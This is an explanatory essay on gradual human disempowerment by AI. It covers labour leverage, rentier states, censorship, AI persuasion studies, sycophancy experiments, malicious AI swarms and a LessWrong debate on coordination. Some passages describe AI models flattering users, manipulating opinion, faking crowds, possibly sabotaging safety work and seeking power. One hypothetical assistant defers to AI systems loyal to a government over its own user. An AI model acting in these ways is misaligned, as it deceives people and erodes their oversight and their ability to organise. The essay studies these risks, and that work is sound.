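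American dockworkers used a different kind of force in October 2024, when about 45,000 of them closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. Analysts estimated the cost at billions of dollars a day. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, secured a pay rise of about 62% over six years and then threatened to strike again over automation. The contract that members approved in February 2025 bars employers from fully automating a port terminal and allows some semi-automated equipment only with guarantees about jobs. It lasts until September 2030.

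Dockworkers on the West Coast had made almost the opposite deal in 1960. They let employers bring in machinery in return for early retirement pay and guaranteed earnings. Shipping containers later let far fewer people handle far more cargo. The older workers were well compensated, and those who remained were powerful because each of them handled so much trade. Automation can therefore concentrate leverage in a small group, while the workers it displaces lose theirs, before it removes that leverage altogether.

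| Group | What gave them force | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Luddites | Costly damage, and neighbours who kept quiet | Surveillance that doesn't rely on informers |
| Swing rioters | Arson, local sympathy and fear of revolution | Policing that doesn't rely on local people |
| Writers | Scripts that studios couldn't get elsewhere | AI scripts that audiences accept and studios can own |
| Dockworkers | Control of a bottleneck in trade | Ports that already run without them |

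### Work that people can withhold

An employer usually gives in to a strike when holding out would cost more than conceding. Suppose a strike costs an insurer £50,000 a day, and meeting the workers' demand would cost £1 million in total. The insurer saves money by conceding if it expects the strike to last more than 20 days. If an AI system can keep 90% of the work going, the strike costs only £5,000 a day, and the workers would have to hold out for more than 200 days without pay.

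The insurer might reach that point long before it had replaced 90% of its staff. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people need years to acquire expertise, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. An AI system that already decides half of the insurer's claims might be able to take on most of the rest on the day the staff walk out. Strikebreakers have always weakened strikes, but employers had to find and often train them first.

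Workers' leverage could also outlast most of their jobs. If the law required a person to approve every large claim, ten claims officers could hold up as much money as a hundred once did. They would be in the same position as the remaining dockworkers, as long as the law stayed in force and the insurer could not easily hire ten other people to sign.

A lasting fall in workers' share of an economy's income would be one measurable sign that companies needed people less. Kulveit and colleagues note that this share has stayed at about 60% in the United States for over a century. Even a lasting fall would not show which workers had lost their leverage.

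### Taxes that states need

The sociologist Charles Tilly traced much of ordinary people's power over the state to war. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he argued that European rulers needed money and men to fight one another, and had to get both from subjects who could hide their goods, refuse to serve or rebel. Rulers often found it easier to bargain than to use force. Over several centuries, their concessions helped create parliaments, courts and civil rights.

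States still depend on their people for money. The American federal government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from personal income taxes and payroll taxes, much of which people pay out of wages. Kulveit and colleagues fear a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, which would not depend on its people for money in the same way.

Oil-rich countries are the closest test. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets its income from natural resources or other outside sources instead of from taxing its people. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested several reasons, including that governments with oil money can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for stronger security forces.

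Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Because countries with oil differ in many ways from countries without it, Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, in some cases from as early as 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm began only in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept most of the profits, but in that decade many governments took control of their oil industries. If they are right, the harm depends on the government itself receiving the money, as it would under a tax on AI profits.

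A field experiment provides better evidence that taxing people makes them demand more from the state. In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Jonathan Weigel studied a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo where few people had ever paid formal taxes. The provincial government sent property tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Residents there became about five percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or hand in an evaluation of its work, an increase of nearly a third. Only 11.6% of owners in those neighbourhoods paid the tax, so being asked to pay may have been enough to make people feel that the government owed them something.

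The experiment studied a weak state that was beginning to tax people, so it can't show what would happen if a rich democracy no longer needed to tax its citizens. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one, but Norwegians also kept working and paying taxes. A government that got most of its revenue from five AI companies would have to bargain with those companies, whose interests might differ from those of its citizens.

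### People who can refuse orders

Rulers also need people to carry out their decisions. During the Swing riots, many magistrates recommended that farmers stop using threshing machines. Lord Melbourne, the minister responsible for public order, had to remind the magistrates in writing that the law protected machines as much as any other property. The local militia could not contain the riots, and the government relied on the army to end them.

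Soldiers sometimes refuse to suppress protests. In Petrograd in 1917, troops who had been firing on crowds mutinied and joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days. In Leipzig in October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against East Germany's government, and the security forces held back. But a refusal can fail if the ruler has other people to call on. Earlier in 1989, a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and the army cleared Tiananmen Square.

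Automated police or weapons would reduce the number of people whose refusal matters. A government that needs 10,000 soldiers to hold a city has to worry about what they and their families think. If it needed only 200 engineers and commanders, it could choose them for loyalty and pay them well. Refusal would still give them leverage, since each could do far more damage by refusing than a single soldier could. But ordinary people would be much less likely to know any of them.

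In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of gradual scenarios, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) thinks that Kulveit and colleagues assume too readily that security forces with AI would prevent a revolt. He objects that their scenario includes many processes that make matters worse and none that counteract them, and he expects serious conflict long before people lose their influence. His examples include the Luddites and the Swing rioters, who support his claim that people resist. But in both cases the state won using human troops, who could have refused to obey.

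### The means to organise

People need to find one another before they can use any leverage they have. In 1812 the British authorities relied on informers to prevent this. The Victorian Web quotes a speaker in Parliament that year who said magistrates had sent ten spies to a single meeting near Manchester, where the spies encouraged the crimes they were supposed to report. Spies were expensive and could be unreliable.

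Modern censorship can be more selective. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could reach them, then checked later which had disappeared. Censors removed about 13% of posts, but posts that harshly criticised the government were no more likely to be removed than others. Censors mainly targeted posts about events that might bring people together, even when the posts supported the government. A resident could therefore criticise her city government but might not learn that her neighbours were planning to meet. If people will only protest once they see others doing so, removing these posts is an efficient way to prevent protests.

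AI has also made surveillance cheaper. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues compared Chinese police purchases of facial recognition systems with reports of local unrest. Police bought more of the technology after unrest in their area. To test whether it reduced unrest, the researchers used the weather, since more people usually protest when it is pleasant outside. Good weather increased unrest less in places where police had already bought more facial recognition. The government contracts also helped the companies develop new products, which gave police better technology to buy. The data on unrest come from news reports, so they omit unreported protests.

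Mass movements have become less successful around the world, although AI is only one possible reason. Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist, counts mass campaigns to remove a government or win independence. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) reports that 65% of nonviolent campaigns in the 1990s succeeded, compared with fewer than 34% of those since 2010. Violent campaigns did worse in both periods. Governments had become better at repression, but the movements had changed too. Peak participation in nonviolent campaigns averaged 2.7% of the population in the 1990s, but only 1.3% since 2010. Chenoweth also thinks that recent movements rely too much on marches, which are easier to arrange online than strikes but put less pressure on governments.

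Many workers have no organisation that could call a strike. In 2024, 9.9% of American employees belonged to a union, about half the share in 1983, and in private companies the figure was 5.9%. Across the rich countries of the OECD, membership fell from about a third of employees in 1975 to 16% in 2018. Membership figures can understate workers' power. In France, few employees belong to a union, but most work under terms that unions negotiated.

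Jedlička suggests that people who lose work to AI may be better placed to organise than earlier workers, because many of them are skilled professionals. The history of Wiltshire's shearmen, who finished woollen cloth, offers some support for this. Hobsbawm says they resisted machines for longer than other workers because they were highly skilled, well organised and able to control who entered the trade. Their attacks in 1802 delayed the spread of machines for years. But most programmers, translators and accountants today don't control who enters their trade, so skill alone may not help them much. Hollywood's writers and the dockworkers, by contrast, belonged to unions that already covered most of their trade.

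### Leverage comes before the grievance

Workers have the most leverage while their employer still needs them, but the most reason to resist once he no longer does. Hobsbawm described this problem among the machine breakers. Employers usually brought in machines when trade was good and jobs were easy to find, so opposition was weak. When hard times returned, "the strategic moment for opposing the new devices was past." Employers had already hired new workers to run the machines, and the displaced workers could only attack the machines from outside.

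Workers may have only a short time in which they are both willing and able to resist automation. Suppose an AI system takes over another 10% of the work at the city's benefits office each year. The officials become angry enough to strike when the system does 40% of the work, but a strike stops being effective once the system does 70%. That gives them three years to act, or a year and a half if the system takes over 20% a year. If they need two years to form a union, they have enough time only at the slower rate. In general, the opportunity lasts (b − a)/v years, where a is the share of work the system does when people become willing to act, b is the share at which their action stops being effective, and v is the share the system takes over each year.

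If a is higher than b, there is no opportunity. This could happen if the city promised that nobody would lose their job and didn't replace people who retired, because the remaining officials might have no complaint until the AI system did 80% of the work. It could also happen if b were low because the city could run more copies of the system during a strike.

People can gain time by acting on a loss they expect instead of waiting until they suffer it. The writers won their terms on AI before it had replaced many of them, and the dockworkers had seen automated terminals elsewhere. Both groups in effect brought *a* close to zero. Acting early is easier for members of one trade, who can picture the machine that would replace them, than for citizens who might lose influence over an entire state. The dockworkers' contract also had an expiry date, which forced both sides to settle the question.

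Union members who strike over a future threat give up wages now to prevent a loss that may never come, or that may come after they retire. Their employer can also use the time before a contract expires to prepare for the next strike. Port employers who cannot fully automate before 2030, for example, can still plan what they will do afterwards.

### Could votes, property and law last longer?

People may keep their influence even when nobody needs their work. Pensioners do little of the work in most economies, but politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers. Many people also own homes, shares or savings that they would keep if they lost their jobs. And courts are supposed to protect everyone's rights, regardless of how productive each person is.

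Pensioners are an encouraging but inconclusive example. They live alongside workers who expect to grow old and often have parents to support, so an attack on pensions threatens the workers too. No country has yet had an electorate in which almost nobody's work was needed.

Aidt and Franck use the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to explain why the vote has a great advantage over other concessions. A crowd can threaten a government only while it is in the street, so a government that promises higher wages can break the promise when the crowd goes home. The right to vote is harder to take back, and people can use it to defend their other gains. The Swing rioters' wage rises soon disappeared, but Britain extended the vote again in 1867, 1884 and 1918.

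Governments have still taken votes away. After the American Civil War, the Constitution gave black men the right to vote, and federal troops helped to protect it. The troops withdrew in 1877, and from 1890 Southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests to stop most black men from voting. Congress did not effectively restore the right until 1965. Southern landowners depended on black workers throughout. This history is a problem for both sides of the argument, because the legal right lost most of its value when nobody with power would enforce it, and the economy's need for black workers, a form of the implicit influence that Kulveit and colleagues emphasize, did not preserve it either.

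Property also depends on who makes the law. Many English villagers had kept cows or sheep on common land until landowners enclosed it with Parliament's approval. Caprettini and Voth found that threshing machines were more strongly associated with riots where landowners had enclosed more land, probably because labourers there had nothing but wages to live on. Widely held shares in AI companies would be more secure than customary grazing rights, since shareholders have documents and, in a democracy, votes. But a government that no longer needed its citizens could tax or dilute small shareholdings with less risk than today.

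Law changes more slowly than the balance of power, and the delay can help people. According to Hobsbawm, Parliament answered a wave of riots by weavers in the west of England in the 1720s with a collective agreement that gave them most of what they wanted. Manufacturers gained influence over the following decades, and by the end of the century the government sided with them. A law that protected people's influence for decades after they lost their economic power would give them time to find other ways to keep it.

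People who still have leverage might therefore do better to ask for lasting rights than for money. The benefits officials could bargain for a pay rise, or for a law entitling every claimant to have an official reconsider a refusal. The law would outlast their contract, and claimants would have a reason to defend it too. But the city would have to keep enough officials who knew how to decide a claim, or the right would be of little use.

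## Does AI-shaped culture make coalitions harder to form?

Officials and claimants who both wanted a right to human reconsideration would have to campaign for it together, although many claimants blame the officials for past refusals. Such a coalition joins groups that may want the same thing for different reasons. Whether they can form one depends partly on culture, the beliefs, customs, stories and news that people share. In AI-shaped culture, AI systems make, select or deliver much of what people read, watch and discuss. People might then keep their votes and unions but find it harder to agree on how to use them.

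### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues compare the spread of ideas to natural selection. Until now, an idea could survive only if people adopted it and passed it on, which kept culture roughly compatible with human needs. They argue in five steps that AI could change this.

1. Useful ideas, such as recipes or ways of settling disputes, often spread because the communities that adopt them do well.
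2. Harmful ideas spread too, but one that ruins its community runs out of people to carry it.
3. AI systems can increasingly write, choose and pass on ideas, so an idea may be able to spread without many people believing it.
4. Ideas that are easy for AI systems to process and transmit may then displace ideas that serve people.
5. AI can also produce and test new versions so quickly that harmful ones spread before people learn to resist them.

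The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, illustrate the second step. They had several thousand members in the mid-19th century, but they could replace those who died only with converts and children they took in. Only a handful of Shakers remain. A network of AI accounts could keep recommending celibacy even after the last Shaker died.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that culture's need for human hosts was an imperfect safeguard. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, and their communities survived. If AI removes this safeguard, people lose protection mainly against ideas destructive enough to wipe out their own followers.

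The paper's early example of an idea that suits machines is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, newspapers wrote about them, and these texts entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. But people spread Sydney because they found it fascinating, and they could still suppress it when they wanted to, since AI companies now usually adjust their products to keep it from appearing.

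The fifth step compares how fast new kinds of manipulation appear with how fast people learn to recognise them. Societies have slowly learned to recognise spam and online radicalisation, and Kulveit and colleagues call such defences cultural "antibodies". Suppose people need five years to learn to recognise each new kind of manipulation. If a new kind appears every ten years, they face one unfamiliar kind half of the time. If one appears every six months, they face ten at once. This assumes that each defence works against only one kind, but some habits protect against many, such as phoning a relative back before sending her money.

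Even if culture gets worse in this way, coalitions may not become harder to form. People who watch bad television can still organise a strike. Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom have used modern technology to make more elaborate art and build stronger ties between tribes, while remaining marginal in the states they live in. They have become better able to work together but lack leverage.

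Whether AI-shaped culture would hinder a coalition depends on what the coalition needs from culture. The officials and claimants need to agree on some facts, such as that nobody can overrule a refusal. They need a shared grievance, so they have to blame the system more than they blame each other. A claimant has to trust an official she has never met to testify as promised. And if one of the claimants' leaders insults the officials in an interview, both sides have to be willing to reconcile.

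### Shared facts

Members of a coalition can disagree about most things, but they need to agree on the basic facts of the problem. They would struggle to campaign against an automated benefits system, for example, if half of them thought officials still overturned its refusals. AI could make this agreement harder to reach by giving people different information, or easier by giving everyone much the same information.

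Experiments on social media give some idea of how much personalised material divides people. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, ran an experiment on 23,377 American users during the 2020 election campaign, cutting what they saw from like-minded sources by about a third. The users saw more from the other side, but their hostility to the other party and their belief in false claims didn't measurably change. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, by contrast, found that increasing or reducing the hostile political content X users saw for ten days moved their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

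Both experiments rearranged existing posts. An AI system can write a different account for each reader, and it may do so simply because it tends to agree with and flatter its users, which researchers call sycophancy. Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that people held more extreme political views after talking to a sycophantic AI. After such a conversation, a claimant who blames lazy officials and an official who blames dishonest claimants could each be more convinced that the other group is at fault.

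Other experiments show AI making people's writing more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from an AI model. Readers thought the stories written with AI were better, but those stories resembled one another more. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) gave Indians and Americans AI writing suggestions, which shifted the Indians' writing towards American styles.

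The two kinds of evidence are compatible, since AI could give people similar phrases for increasingly different opinions. Similar phrases might help a coalition by letting claimants who don't write well, or who speak another language, put their complaint in terms that officials and lawyers recognise. But people who rely on the same few assistants may also miss the same things. If none of the assistants mentions that residents could challenge the benefits system in court, the whole coalition may overlook that option, much as the councillors overlooked the clinic that their AI assistant left off its list.

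Identical answers also wouldn't give people common knowledge. Suppose 10,000 residents each ask an assistant about the benefits system, and it correctly tells them that no official overturned a refusal last year. None of them knows that the others asked, whereas readers of a newspaper's front page can assume their neighbours have seen it too. Private conversations with AI could therefore leave people better informed but no readier to act together, even if every answer is accurate and unbiased.

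### A grievance that survives an argument

Two people can agree on the facts but disagree about whether anyone has been wronged. If AI is very good at changing opinions, a company could use it to talk people out of a grievance.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive AI is. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

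The debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with an unrelated chat, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the policy they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as AI's.

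AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters with extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making false ones.

But most of the effect wore off. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. This decay wouldn't matter to a company trying to win a vote next week, but a company that wanted to keep residents content for years would have to keep talking to them. That would be easiest for a company whose assistant they already used every day.

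Campaigners can use persuasive AI too. At about four 14-minute conversations an hour, 100 volunteers who each gave ten hours could hold about 4,000. An AI system could hold that many at once, which would help a campaign whose supporters prefer to leave the work to others. Hackenburg and colleagues say that cheap persuasion might help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer opponents. But if both sides have it, power could pass to the companies that build the models, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for, and they have an interest in the outcome of any dispute over AI.

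Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting her to a meeting. In the researchers' last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21p compared with an unrelated chat, and professional canvassers raised it by 7p. Donating is easier than joining a protest, because a donor doesn't have to take a risk or wait to see what others do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compares ways of turning opinions into political action, such as helping people plan when and where they will act, or telling them that they are the kind of person who lives by their values. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, earlier work has shown that AI can get people to sign petitions and donate money. That work also suggests that conversations full of facts, which are best at changing opinions, are less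 effective at producing political action.

### Crowds that don't exist

A company or government could mislead people about how many others share their grievances, without changing the grievances themselves. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about swarms of AI agents that keep up separate identities online while working towards a common goal. Older bots were easy to catch because they posted the same text at the same time. The agents in a swarm could each write differently, remember past conversations and adjust to replies, with little human supervision. Together they could make an opinion seem widely supported.

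Suppose 1,000 residents post in a city forum, and 300 of them object to the benefits system. Another resident will speak up if at least a quarter of the posters object, so she joins them. If someone adds 500 fake accounts that post praise for the system, the share of objectors falls to 20% and she says nothing. Adding fake posts can hide a grievance without the deletions that censors need, which people may notice.

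People faked public support on a huge scale before modern AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, and a college student who opposed the repeal had submitted another 7.7 million. The commission repealed the rule, but its majority already wanted to, so the fake comments may have made no difference to the outcome. However, they made the comments much harder to use as evidence of what the public thought.

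AI makes such messages harder to tell from real ones. In *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation*, Kreps and Kriner (2023) sent more than 7,000 American state legislators emails, some written by students and others by an AI model. The legislators' offices answered the AI's emails almost as often as the students'.

It is much less certain whether fake support changes what people believe or do. Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms they expect from swarms as conditional, and they mention Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter. In that campaign, 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. But people ran those accounts by hand, and a swarm could be cheaper and more adaptable. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which looks at Mali and Ethiopia, describes the full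 capabilities of swarms as still emerging. It suggests that the most likely near-term threat combines AI, which supplies the volume, with people, who supply the local knowledge and credibility.

Attempts to stop swarms could also hurt real coalitions. Schroeder and colleagues say it is hard to distinguish a swarm from ordinary people who suddenly start posting about the same thing. If a platform has 1,000 genuine campaigns and 50 swarms, a detector that catches 90% of the swarms and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine campaigns will flag 45 swarms and 50 genuine campaigns. If the platform removed everything flagged, it would remove more genuine campaigns than swarms. Opponents could also accuse a campaign's members of being bots. The members would find this hard to disprove online but could do so by meeting in a public square, which suggests that physical gatherings will matter more as online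 support becomes easier to fake.

### Trust and repair

Trust between strangers was falling in the United States long before chatbots. The share of Americans who told the General Social Survey that most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. A further fall would therefore be weak evidence that AI was the cause.

*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein et al., 2023) found that AI can both help and harm trust between strangers. In the experiment, pairs of people talked by text, and some could choose from AI-suggested replies. People who used the suggestions wrote more warmly, and their partners found them more cooperative. But people who suspected their partner of using AI thought worse of that partner. An official who lets AI polish her messages to the claimants might seem friendlier, as long as they don't suspect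 it.

Most of the evidence on repair comes from quarrels between people who know each other. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. The study also used posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. When the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, the models' answers contradicted that judgment 51% of the time.

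They then tested the effect of such advice. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. Participants in both experiments then rated how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change their behaviour. Willingness to repair the conflict was 28% lower with the sycophantic AI in the first experiment and 10% lower in the second. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a version of this work in *Science* in March, reporting three experiments with 2,405 people in all.

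These figures probably overstate the effect of flattery alone. In the live experiment, the researchers told the other AI to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the 10% gap may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. A neutral AI would have helped to separate the two effects. In one study from *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. After a single conversation, those who had talked to the sycophantic AI were no more likely to blame the other person and no worse at seeing that person's point of view.

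Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most of them had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and the rest had none. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference was small and the measure was exploratory. The sycophantic group didn't spend less time with other people, so the researchers think the AI changed how people felt about socializing more than how much they socialized.

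Another of their experiments may matter more for coalitions. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI about a personal problem, people felt more strongly that they had talked about it enough, and they expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand. In the Saudi survey, men who rarely discussed women's employment with friends were the most mistaken about what other men thought. If a claimant complains to an AI about a refusal and feels no need to tell anyone else, her neighbours won't learn that she shares their complaint. Ibrahim and colleagues measured the time people spent together, which wouldn't reveal this, because she could see her friends as often as before and not bring it up.

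Sycophancy might even strengthen a grievance. In both of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who got the sycophantic replies were more convinced that they were in the right. A claimant who is sure the city has wronged her may be readier to protest than one who wonders whether she filled in the form badly. But the same certainty could make her harder to work with when she falls out with an ally. Coalitions need members who can stay angry at an opponent and still forgive their allies, and a flattering assistant isn't particularly likely to encourage that forgiveness.

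Repair also depends much more on a few people than on the average member. Suppose the claimants' leader walks out of a joint meeting and asks an AI whether she was right to. If the answer is yes and she refuses to go back, the coalition may be over, whatever the other 2,000 members think. So a 10% average fall in willingness to apologise could destroy a few coalitions and have no effect on most.

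Users may not welcome a less flattering assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of AI and choose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose another AI to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

### People who would defend AI

Some people may come to see limits on AI as an attack on a friend. Jedlička suggests that emotional attachment to AI, together with jobs and incomes that depend on the industry, could produce a bloc of "AI-loyalists". He thinks it is just as possible that people who feel restricted by AI will rebel against it. Both are hypotheses, and he says there is no conclusive evidence yet that AI replaces human relationships in the long term.

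Estimates of how many people have such attachments depend on what researchers count. Ibrahim and colleagues cite surveys in which 12% of American teenagers and more than 20% of young adults turned to chatbots for personal support. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, reported that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion, a chatbot designed for personal conversation, and that about half used one at least a few times a month. But personal talk is a small part of how people use general-purpose assistants. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) found that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% were games or role play. Using a chatbot for support also doesn't show that someone would be willing to campaign for it.

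Some users have campaigned for one, though. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested online, including some who described the older model as a friend. Within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. The company retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

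These users had advantages that people facing a gradual loss of influence lack. They all lost the same thing on the same day, they knew which company to blame, and many of them could cancel a subscription. They were also fighting an AI company's decision, so they shouldn't be counted as supporters of the industry. Someone who loves her AI companion may still want a human official to decide her benefits claim. She would be more likely to side with AI companies if a law threatened her companion, for example by banning assistants from remembering personal conversations. Campaigners who want to keep people in charge of public institutions could avoid turning her against them by leaving companions out of their demands.

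A small number of devoted users could still have a large effect, as sugar growers do, because they would follow the issue more closely than most of the people a restriction would protect.

### From individuals to coalitions

Researchers have shown that AI can change what individuals believe, how they feel about a quarrel and whether they give money. Those changes would make a coalition fail only if they lasted long enough to affect how people treat potential allies, and if they affected enough people, or the right people, in the same way. The experiments cover the initial effects on individuals much better than these later steps.

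| What a coalition needs | Effect shown in individuals | Link to coalitions still untested in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Shared facts | More extreme views after sycophantic conversations, more similar writing | Whether groups become less able to agree on what happened |
| Shared grievance | Large changes in opinion that mostly fade within months | Whether people leave or never join a campaign |
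| Trust between strangers | Warmer exchanges, but less trust in suspected AI users | Whether separate groups stop making agreements |
| Willingness to repair quarrels | Less intention to apologise than after criticism from AI | Whether alliances break up more often |

Even if AI-shaped culture has only small average effects on individuals, adding them up wouldn't show whether it makes coalitions harder to form. In Granovetter's model, a slight change in people's thresholds for joining a riot could decide whether it spread. A similar change in willingness to trust or apologise might likewise have no effect in one town and prevent a coalition in the next.

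A direct test would have to compare groups. Researchers could recruit tenants' associations that were considering a joint campaign, and give members of some a sycophantic assistant and members of others a neutral one. After six months, they could count how many associations had agreed on a demand, met with another association, or resumed work together after a dispute. Because members influence one another, each association would count as roughly one observation. The 1,364 people in the three-week study would make only about 45 associations of 30 members, which may be too few to detect anything but a large effect.

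## Could AI help people coordinate in time?

Although a flattering assistant may keep residents apart, a truthful one could warn them that they were losing control of the benefits system while they could still get it back. Several critics of the disempowerment argument base their optimism on this possibility. Most of the debate took place in 2025 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where AI safety researchers discuss one another's work.

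### Dealing with the problem as it appears

One critic, in rough notes on the original paper, argues that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. People have to prepare in advance for a sudden takeover, but they would understand a gradual loss of influence far better once it had begun, and they would have more capable AI to help them respond. If the loss ever threatened everyone's survival, everyone would have a strong reason to stop it.

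The critic also doubts that AI systems would spend many years obedient enough not to seize power but still serving people badly, as the scenario requires. Developers could set millions of AI systems to work on fixing the poor service. If the systems were fairly trustworthy, they would probably make progress, and each improvement would help with the next. If they sabotaged the work, people would face the more familiar danger of AI that seeks power.

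The critic's other main argument is that only a few people would have to coordinate. Two countries and a small number of companies lead in AI, and their leaders deal with one another repeatedly. If the payoffs are the same as for the two insurers, holding back brings 3 a round for as long as both do it. Going ahead brings 4 once and 2 in every later round, if the rival retaliates. Holding back is then at least as good whenever the chance of another round is one half or more. But this assumes that the rival can retaliate in a later round. If going ahead once gave a country a permanent lead, the threat of retaliation would not deter it.

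The critic then tries to make the best case that coordination would fail. Hundreds of executives and officials might have to agree, and many would believe that their rivals had behaved too badly to deserve a deal. Verification could also fail, because one country's AI could check another's only by inspecting its code and training data, and the second country would refuse in case the inspector passed on its secrets. The critic finds this story coherent but unlikely. If developers solve the problem of making AI do what people intend, the critic guesses that all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

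An agreement among a few dozen leaders would be little comfort to the residents, because it could protect the leaders' influence without protecting anyone else's. The critic accepts that states may lose their reason to serve citizens, and that owners and officials could end up with most of the power.

### What would a faithful adviser change?

Some commenters on the original paper think that people would lose much less influence if each had an AI adviser that was loyal to them. Before handing a company's decisions to an AI system, its directors would ask their own advisers what would happen, and they would choose something else if the advisers predicted that they would lose control. The directors wouldn't need to coordinate, because each would be protecting their own position. An AI system could still make every daily decision, as long as people kept the profits and the right to change its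 goals.

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, agrees that personal AI representatives would help "at the margin", but he doesn't think they would be enough. In the exchange over the original paper, he also objected that developers don't build present systems to be loyal to individual users, and he doubts that anyone seriously tries to. He imagines an assistant that truthfully tells its user that avoiding disempowerment would take a massive reform of the government. It then says that it can't help her destabilise the government, because it runs under the supervision of other AI systems loyal to that government, and offers her advice on her mental health.

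Kulveit's second objection is that powerful people control their institutions less than the commenters assume. A chief executive or prime minister gets money and status partly by serving the organisation, and may come to want whatever it needs. His example is the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name. Medieval kings had a large say in what was collected and could spend the money, but today's king has almost no say. Another commenter replied that kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and later drove out James II, and the kings who followed gave way partly because they remembered this. On this reading, the history supports Kulveit's point that a title can outlast its power, but it doesn't suggest that the holder would fail to notice the loss.

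Good advice can also fail when many people have to act on it. Another participant pointed to climate change, where governments have had expert reports for decades and still do too little. On a smaller scale, the resident who spends £20 on a campaign would get back 5p, so a faithful adviser would tell her to keep her money.

Some people would rather not hear an AI's advice. Leaders often appoint advisers who agree with them, and an AI that respects its user's wish not to question her beliefs is in one sense serving her well. A defender of AI advisers replied that people who do listen would keep their influence, so humanity would lose some of its control once instead of gradually losing all of it. But if only 1% of people listened, that single loss could still reduce humanity's control a hundredfold.

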